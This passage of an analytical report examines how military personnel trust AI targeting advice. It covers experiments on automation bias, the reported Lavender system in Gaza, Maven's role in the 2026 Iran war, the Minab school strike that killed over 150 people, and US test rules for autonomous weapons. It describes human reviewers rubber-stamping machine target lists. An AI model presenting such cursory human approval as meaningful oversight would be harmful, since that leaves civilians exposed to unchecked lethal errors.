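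Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The cadets are also future officers, while the people who identify aircraft at a console are often enlisted.

### Strikes that endanger more civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) comes closest to answering the question about stakes. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky describes the same findings from work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the project's design, in which either an AI or human analysts provide intelligence about a target and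 personnel assess it.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. More detail about the basis for a recommendation reduced the gap and, according to Shereshevsky, eliminated it. He found no sign of automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. He gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether the gap is large enough to change how an army fights.

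The natural reading is that high stakes make people trust AI less. It is also possible that officers' opinion of the software stays the same, and that greater danger to civilians raises the standard any recommendation has to meet. Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right 95% of the time and the software 90% of the time. A correct strike does 1 unit of good, a mistaken one does 4 units of harm, and waiting does neither good nor harm. Approving a strike then does more good than harm on average if the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be right. This is the reliance threshold, and both sources are above it, so the officer approves recommendations from either one.

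Now suppose that the strike will also do 0.6 units of harm to bystanders, whether or not the target is right. The good from a correct strike falls to 0.4, the harm from a mistaken one rises to 4.6, and the threshold becomes 4.6/5, or 0.92. The officer now approves the analysts' recommendation and rejects the software's, although the officer's confidence in each is unchanged. The small difference in confidence between the two had no effect on the decision when the risk was lower. To tell these interpretations apart, researchers would have to ask participants how likely each source was to be right, as well as whether they would approve the strike.

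The finding of no automation bias is also limited, because comparing the software with human analysts shows only whether people defer to it more than to other people, not whether they defer too much. If officers approved 90% of the strikes recommended by an analyst and 80% of those recommended by the software, the result would count as algorithm aversion. But if only half of those strikes were justified, the officers would be trusting both too much.

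A preference for human intelligence can be reasonable rather than a bias. An officer may have good reason to think the software's advice is worse, or may value being able to ring an analyst and ask questions. Someone also has to answer for a mistaken strike, and an officer can share that responsibility with a colleague whose advice they relied on, but not with software.

Approval may depend on many things besides trust. Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, is a security technologist's post that reprints the study's abstract. One commenter reports that vengeful feelings towards the enemy, conservative politics and being male were all associated with higher approval of strikes. Another wonders whether the personnel were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. That is a fair worry about all four studies, and probably most serious for this one, since its participants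 had professional reasons to look responsible.

### How the studies differ

Only the Israeli study varied the stakes. Every decision in it was about killing someone, so it compared a dangerous choice with a more dangerous one.

| Experiment | What the stakes were | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes with a robot | Always lethal, with civilians at risk either way | The participant's answers before and after random advice | People reversed 58–67% of the answers that the robot disputed |
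| Aircraft identification in nine countries | Always military | Human or AI advice, and people with more or less AI background | People switched in 23% of rounds, most often at moderate levels of background |
| Aircraft identification at West Point | Always military | Cadets and similar members of the public | Cadets switched about half as often |
| Replica of an Israeli targeting system | Lethal, with more or fewer civilians at risk | Human or AI intelligence | People preferred human intelligence, especially when more civilians were at risk |

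Part of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers counted. The 58–67% in the robot study is a share of the answers that the robot disputed, while the 23% in the aircraft study is a share of all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. Advice that is right at random half the time will dispute about half of people's first answers. If people rarely change an answer that the adviser agreed with, 23% of all rounds is about 46% of disputed answers. That is still lower than in the robot study, but the gap is much smaller.

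Whether deferring to a robot helps or hurts depends on how accurate the robot is. If a person is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements, a robot that guesses lowers their accuracy to 58%, while a robot that is right 90% of the time raises it to 82%. The robot study is therefore evidence that people can fail to detect a useless adviser when they get no feedback, but it doesn't show that they would be better off ignoring a good one. Soldiers who never learn whether the people they killed were fighters lack feedback in much the same way as Holbrook's participants.

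People also need advice less when they can see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had to remember one of eight pictures that had flashed past. By contrast, in experiments the Australian Army Research Centre describes, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in their own perception. An officer in a command post often sees only what the software and other people pass on, so rejecting the software's advice may mean relying on another report.

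None of the experiments reproduced the working conditions that tend to increase reliance. The aircraft task put people under pressure for seconds at a time, but the whole West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Holbrook and colleagues say their own task was not particularly stressful. How carefully people answer ten or 12 questions is weak evidence of how carefully they would review the four-hundredth recommendation of a night shift. This may help explain why wartime reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, describe much quicker approval than the Israeli experiment would suggest.

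The robot and targeting studies reach opposite conclusions about trust, but in both, people hesitated more when the machine's advice favoured killing. Holbrook's participants changed their minds more easily after identifying an enemy than after identifying a civilian, and the Israeli personnel were most wary of the software when a strike would harm many bystanders. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. If that is the cause, the hesitation should shrink or reverse in air defence, where holding fire could sink the ship. An experiment on missile warnings could test this by varying only which mistake is deadlier.

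### Better judgement or more acceptance?

The Israeli study found that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to its abstract, encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. The commenter on Schneier's post says the explanations consisted of three pieces of source data behind each recommendation and appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the evidence for their effect comes from comparing two experiments, and other differences between the groups may have contributed.

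A smaller gap between human and AI intelligence could mean that officers judged the software's recommendations better, or only that they accepted more of them. Let g be the share of good recommendations that officers approve and w the share of bad ones. Their ability to tell the two apart is

g − w.

Suppose that without explanations officers approve 60% of good recommendations and 40% of bad ones, a difference of 20 points. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 60%, officers are less averse to the AI but no better at judging its recommendations, because the difference is still 20 points. They would approve more lawful strikes and more mistaken ones. If the figures instead become 75% and 25%, the difference grows to 50 points and the explanations have improved officers' judgement, as their designers hoped.

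The Israeli results show that explanations made officers more willing to approve recommendations from AI relative to those from human intelligence. They don't show whether explanations improved judgement, because testing that would require some recommendations known to be wrong. The "more thoughtful" interpretation could still be true, since officers who can see an intercepted call or a photograph have something to check beyond a bare recommendation. But persuasive evidence can also support a bad recommendation, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. According to that review, the most effective designs make people verify the output independently.

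Holbrook and colleagues suggest two such designs. A system could make users deliberate before it shows a recommendation, or show one only when they ask. Techniques like these reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but it is unknown whether they would do so in a command post. The aircraft task would be a good first test because its right answers are known. Researchers could give some cadets an explanation and make others wait for the recommendation, then count how many correct and incorrect recommendations each group follows.

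## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli and US militaries used targeting software heavily before researchers had worked out how carefully officers review its recommendations. Israel used it from 2023 to find people to bomb in Gaza, and the United States used it in 2026 to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of a war with Iran. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. Those who spoke about Gaza described people accepting targets far more readily than Israeli personnel did in the experiments with a replica system.

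### What Lavender reportedly did

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed a program called Lavender. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) wrote that the army designed it to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. It reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who, Abraham says, served in the war and were directly involved in AI targeting.

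The Conversation describes two related systems that +972 also reported on. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. A strike on a correctly identified fighter could therefore kill his relatives too.

According to the officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war for using Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to ask why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and described normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Another, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said the check took "just a few seconds".

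The Israeli military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI in Gaza, but it disputes this account of how they use it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who glances at a name for 20 seconds and approves it has still formally made the decision.

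The use of AI is established, but the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the lack of any duty to check are allegations. They are detailed, and they come from six officers who say they did the work. Six people cannot show what was typical of a whole army, though, and those who talk to reporters may be the ones most troubled by what they saw. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian, which let a second newsroom examine them, but both relied on the same six officers.

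### Twenty seconds, or nine times in ten?

The Philadelphia Inquirer called the 20 seconds deeply troubling but said the claim that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time was arguably worse. If that rate held across the whole list, Lavender had misidentified some 3,700 people as fighters. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these mistakes, because any man mistaken for a fighter would pass. If the check caught one error in 20, the share of wrong targets would fall only from 10% to 9.5%.

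Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a small team could manage in a week. A proper check taking an hour per name would have kept 18 people busy for a year. The head of an Israeli intelligence unit had complained, in a book published under a pseudonym, of a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. Lavender could remove the bottleneck in finding targets, but removing the one in approving them required people to stop checking.

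An officer who approves targets quickly may still have calibrated trust. The officer might know that one name in ten is wrong and approve it anyway because commanders have accepted that error rate. The dispute is then about how much harm a mistake does. Under the reliance threshold, to justify acting on advice that is right 90% of the time, commanders would have to believe that the harm of killing the wrong man is less than nine times the sum of the gain from killing a real fighter and the loss from letting one go. This condition is harder to meet when a target's family is at home, because a strike harms them whether or not the identification is right.

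A list that is 90% accurate on average can also include names that are much less likely to be correct. Suppose the 20,000 strongest names on such a list were right 95% of the time. For the whole list of 37,000 to be 90% accurate, about 16% of the other 17,000 names would have to be wrong. A commander who wants more targets can get them by accepting weaker evidence, and the officer with 20 seconds to check a name may not know that the evidence is weaker.

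If the officers' account is accurate, the most important act of trust was the general approval, and individual officers had little room to withhold their own trust. Telling them more about Lavender's reliability would have done little good unless they could also reject names or spend longer reviewing them.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets (Hudson, 2026, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). Senior officials said that it picked out top-priority targets in Iran and helped to choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Planners click, drag and drop within a single program, so hours or days of work take minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to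 blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Highlighting a building for an analyst to examine requires less trust in the model than suggesting it as a target.

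The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help within 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds. Planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years, so this pace does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack, which gave reviewers much more to check.

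At the same level of reliability, a targeting process makes more mistakes as it handles more targets. One that is right 999 times in 1,000 would still produce about one mistake on the first day and 13 in the first month.

Pentagon figures that Bloomberg obtained in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeated after the war began, showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The figures are old, later versions may do much better, and identifying objects is only one part of targeting. Still, the figures suggest that commanders valued Maven mainly for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command (Centcom) and directed the war, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

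### How a school came to be a target

On the first morning of the war, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no official account, but reporters have worked out most of what went wrong, and little of it originated with AI.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis showing that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A Reuters investigation, republished by the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, easily found the school online.

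The US military still listed the building as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

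An American official gave the same account to the Associated Press. According to its article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who developed the targets did not know.

Outdated imagery is a weaker explanation for the strike than it first appears. The New York Times reported that the pictures were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter that summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, someone looking for a school could have recognised one even in the old pictures. A reviewer who reads "naval facility" in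 the database may mistake a playground for a parade ground, much as the *Vincennes* crew mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking aircraft.

Several safeguards could still have caught the mistake:

- An optional process called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.
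- The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work in its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre then stopped its work on updating it.
- Centcom's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg.
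- Officials had warned that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was old. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that senior commanders ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency".

Teachers at the school heard about bombing in Tehran that morning and began phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and was at the supermarket ten minutes later when he heard the explosions. The local governor said the strike came at about 10:45 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

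### Did people trust Maven too much?

By September 2026, Bloomberg had spoken to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes they gave, alongside the old intelligence and imagery. According to Erfan's summary, some Centcom staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

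This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff seem to have relied on Maven for a task that its maker says it was never meant to do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In Lee and See's terms, the staff may have misunderstood the system's purpose rather than its performance, and accuracy figures would not have corrected that mistake.

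Palantir's reply is partly fair, because a program that accurately displays a wrong database entry has not malfunctioned. But Palantir also sells a tool that gathers intelligence from many sources into one place, and a neat display can easily lead users to think that the intelligence has been checked for inconsistencies. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. This makes the staff's expectation seem more reasonable, though it does not show that the earlier version was defective.

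The misunderstanding was dangerous because it could remove a check without anyone noticing. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of outdated entries when they look for them, and an automated check catches 80% of the rest, so 4% get through. If the reviewers stop looking because they count on an automated check that does not exist, every outdated entry gets through.

Others blame people. Semafor's sources said humans working from old information were responsible. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined so much as a career during two decades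 of counterterrorism that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

The fatal error was in the database before Maven used it. Whether AI contributed depends on whether planners would have caught the error in a slower campaign. If they had needed hours for each target, they could not have attacked 1,000 in a day, and someone might have used that time to look at a recent photograph or search for the school's name. They might also have copied the same wrong entry, as earlier reviewers did. Maven probably did little to increase the number of bad targets that reached the reviewers, but the pace it allowed left them less chance of catching one. Erfan's headline makes a stronger claim, that the Pentagon blames AI.

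### How many people died

Reports of the number of dead range from about 150 to more than 175:

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, that evening | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount | Not given |
| Iranian state media | About 150 the next day, later 168 | Not given |
| Iranian officials, as reported by Reuters in July | More than 175 | Not given |
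| Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian casualties | 157 to 168 | 123 |
| Newsweek, in November | 156 | 120 |

The strike killed at least 157 people, and perhaps about ten more. Airwars' figures are the best supported, because it spent months matching the dead to names. It identified 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff. Newsweek's count is almost the same. The full toll is uncertain because many remains were unrecognisable and Iran had published no list of names, according to the Associated Press. Iran's government also used the deaths in its propaganda and made the number 168 a symbol, which its footballers wore on pins at the World Cup.

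### What the Pentagon has not published

The US military privately accepted responsibility fairly quickly. On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school through a "targeting error", using long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. President Donald Trump had blamed Iran, and as late as June he said, "I don't think it was us."

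A general from outside Centcom led a fuller investigation and, according to CNN, submitted the findings in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that by July more than two dozen Democratic senators were demanding an unclassified version. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing, and Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". It was still secret on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

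The public still has no official account of who approved the target, whether anyone vetted it, what Maven displayed about it or how many missiles hit the school. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times, but their conclusion has become public only through leaks. Centcom would not discuss AI's role while the inquiry was open.

Erfan reports that the United Nations, which has been more forthcoming, found that the strike likely met the legal definition of a war crime. Iranian officials also call it a war crime, while the United States says it never intentionally targets civilians. Settling that disagreement depends heavily on what commanders knew and what precautions they took, and the unpublished findings should cover both.

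### Checking afterwards

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", which he thinks the debate about humans and machines misses. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. An army that does not assess the effects of AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

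Such checks would give targeting officers the feedback that Holbrook's participants lacked. The Iran war could have provided an unusually large amount of this feedback, because Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes. Investigators who examined a random 1,000 of them could expect to find about one mistake if the error rate were one in 1,000, and about 20 if it were one in 50. They would learn far more about the process this way than from any peacetime exercise.

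After the Minab strike, Centcom completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available information, almost always follows a strike of this importance. But CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July, and that Centcom had "locked down" interviews that might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. One source said the agency could not begin while the independent investigation was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment by the agency contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and its director lost his job. Analysts who remember that have a reason to avoid investigating too closely.

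Even people who want to check can't compare strikes made with and without AI if the military has no record of which are which. When Airwars asked about a man who died during American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. In Iran, the comparison is difficult because so few strikes went ahead without Maven.

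Checking after strikes, which Lewis emphasizes, cannot save the people killed in the first mistaken one. At 1,000 targets a day, hundreds more attacks may follow before anyone finishes assessing the first. Checks before a strike therefore have to catch errors like the one in Minab, and later assessments show whether those checks work. Lewis would presumably agree, since he also wants armed forces to ask for civilian-protection features in their AI tools, which he says they rarely do.

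### Who withdrew trust?

Use of Maven grew after Minab, which suggests that disasters don't reliably destroy trust. In March, while the military was still investigating the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status intended to secure its funding and spread it across the armed forces. Hudson finds the timing troubling. The decision is less clear evidence of continued trust than it looks, because such decisions take a long time to prepare and this one was probably under way before the war. But the Pentagon could have postponed it.

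*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said it had also used Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. The government was defending Musk's data centre in court at the time, so it had a reason to make Grok sound important. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and it did not begin with Minab.

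Little is publicly known about the operators. Some may have started double-checking what Maven shows them, which would be a healthy change, but outsiders couldn't see it. Commanders clearly kept using Maven. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests that his command still trusted the system that helps produce the list.

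Distrust is easiest to see in Congress. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth to ask about AI's role in choosing targets. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also complained that Congress had not received enough information. But most of this was distrust of the Pentagon. The senators' letter in July asked for the findings and a plan to prevent another such strike, which would be reasonable requests even if no AI had been involved.

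Palantir seems to expect more trouble. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company as emphasising civilian protection ahead of a divided Washington. The new checks in Maven may be a real improvement, but they are also a selling point for Palantir. Buyers would need to know how many outdated targets the checks catch, especially as staff who hear about them may feel even less need to check targets themselves.

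There is less evidence about allies. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, but that doubt came from Ukraine's own war. American public support for the Iran war fell sharply, and Trump has acknowledged that it probably hurt Republicans in November's elections. Voters had many reasons to dislike a long war, so this is almost no evidence of how much they trust Maven.

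Trust may have survived partly because officials could blame problems outside the software. The database was old, reviewers had missed a correction and Hegseth had cut the staff, so a commander could conclude that Maven worked and needed better data. Another possible reason is that one known disaster in 13,500 strikes is a rate of less than 0.01%. That rate leaves out undiscovered mistakes, and the mistaken destruction of a house with one family inside is much easier to miss than that of a school.

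The Patriot shootdowns suggest a less comfortable explanation, that a system may be more likely to be restricted when the people who control it are also at risk from its mistakes. The US Air Force could restrict Patriot because it had operational control, and its own aircrew were at risk. The people with authority over Maven were not at risk from its mistakes, and the families in Minab had no authority over it. Two cases can't prove this explanation, particularly as Patriot misidentified its targets itself, while Maven seems to have passed on someone else's error.

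## Proof before use: test rules and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

An armed force that seldom finds out whom its strikes hit has to get most of its evidence about a system before using it, and test rules are meant to ensure that it does. In 2026 the American rules came under strain as the Pentagon set out to field AI much faster, while Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for certain purposes.

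### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails in a share q of its uses, and testers run n trials that are independent of one another and representative of real use. The chance that every trial succeeds is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the testers see no failures, they can ask how large q could be before such a run of luck became implausible. With the usual cut-off of 5%, they solve (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

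q ≈ 3/n.

Thirty trials without a failure show only that the system fails less than about one time in ten. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. That standard is reasonable for a targeting system. American forces carried out about 13,500 strikes in Iran, so even at that rate they could expect one or two mistakes.

A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two failures raise it to about 63,000. If engineers change the system after a failure, the count should arguably go back to zero, because the repaired system is not the one that passed the earlier trials. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 uses, ten times better than required, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

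Running 30,000 live trials at ten per working day would take about 12 years. A computer can simulate that many overnight, but the results apply to the simulated world, which contains only what its designers thought to include. Testers also learn little from repeating a scenario in which the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. If they run 30 such scenarios 1,000 times each, they learn about as much as they would from 30 trials.

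Short tests are much better at exposing bad systems than at certifying good ones. A system that fails one time in ten has about a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 trials. So running 30 trials is still very useful for an army that can't run 30,000.

### What a new tactic or an update does to the result

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an enemy tries to create conditions that the trials didn't cover. Suppose 30,000 clean trials have shown a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The enemy then finds a decoy that fools the system half the time, and uses it in 1% of engagements. The system now fails in at least 0.5% of its uses, 50 times the rate that the tests seemed to rule out, even though the test result was correct for the conditions tested. Random trials also understate the danger of faults that an enemy can learn to trigger, because a fault that appears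 once in 100,000 random trials may then appear every day.

Updating a system weakens the evidence from earlier trials because they tested a different version. That evidence is still useful if the new version behaves much like the old one, but with software that learns from examples, this is hard to know without retesting. Retraining can make a target recogniser better on average but worse at recognising one kind of vehicle. Rerunning the old tests will catch some of these changes, but only in the situations those tests covered.

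### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats described this wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

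The directive sets several conditions for using such weapons:

- Realistic tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. (The Patriot crew that made a launcher "ready" and thereby fired it lacked exactly this knowledge.)
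- Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it.
- Officials must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. If the algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs fresh approval at both stages.

On paper, the last of these covers both new enemy tactics and updates. But much depends on who decides that a change is substantial and what counts as sufficient confidence. The directive's policy sets no figure for either "substantial" or "sufficient", and leaves a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum reliability thresholds.

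Some important systems are also exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they select equipment rather than people as targets. It seems to cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. The exemption is understandable for weapons that must react quickly, but the review would take place years before an attack. The directive still requires testing for these weapons.

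The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system. That probably excludes programs like Maven, which recommend targets for people to approve, even though their mistakes can kill as many people as a weapon's can. Just Security also points out that it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action would fit.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend more on policy than on engineering. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. By some measures they could count as autonomous, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If commanders later removed that step, the drone would need senior approval as an autonomous weapon. Its good record would come from flights in which a person could still have caught its mistakes.

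### The British and European approaches

Britain's equivalent, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and covers AI in defence generally, so it should apply to software that recommends targets. According to the British training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, JSP 936 requires people who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced, and to understand their systems' behaviour and limits. Designs should be transparent enough for operators to predict what a system will do. Teams must assess performance and manage risks throughout a system's life, and the process includes an ethical risk assessment.

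These requirements deal more with people and procedures than with how low a failure rate has to be. The Ministry of Defence has a separate discussion card for project teams on how to decide whether a system is reliable enough, which suggests it leaves much of that judgement to them.

In 2025, a European Defence Agency working group imagined what one drone operator would need to know. Her drone can finish an attack on its own after enemy jamming cuts the radio link. It can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles, so she keeps its autonomous mode off while it crosses her own lines. Enemy armoured vehicles are approaching fast in clouds of dust that may confuse the AI. A colleague has just lost contact with a drone while steering it by hand. She switches on the autonomous mode, confirms the target and loses the picture several hundred metres from it. A teammate watching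 through another drone tells her the vehicle has stopped.

This is the third time she has used the new drone in the field. Even if all three attacks had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%. Her own experience is almost useless as evidence, so she has to rely on what testers found and what her trainers told her.

The working group suggests giving her an estimate of how likely the drone is to track and hit this target in these conditions. Her training should cover what the drone will do if it loses the target, since searching for the same vehicle is very different from choosing another. The training should also be updated for new versions of the AI, which may behave differently. Because she can't call off the attack once the link fails, the working group wants people to settle the rules beforehand, which it calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach. These suggestions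 are sensible, but she can't be given a reliable estimate for fast vehicles in dust unless someone has tested the drone under those conditions.

### Revisions in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. No updated directive seems to have become public by early December.

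The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also calls for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Weapons should be robust in this sense, but that is very hard to show with a finite number of trials.

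Just Security hopes the update will also clarify some definitions. Under the current directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks. If they may, the operator's decision covers much less of what the weapon does.

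### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In his memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is roughly how well an AI's behaviour matches what people want from it.

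Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The law requires some operational testing, but Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

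The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. To show within a month that a new model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need to run 1,000 trials a day without a failure. That is feasible for software that summarises documents, but not for a weapon that has to face a mock enemy on a range. Many of the three million people due to get these models will use them for work like summarising documents.

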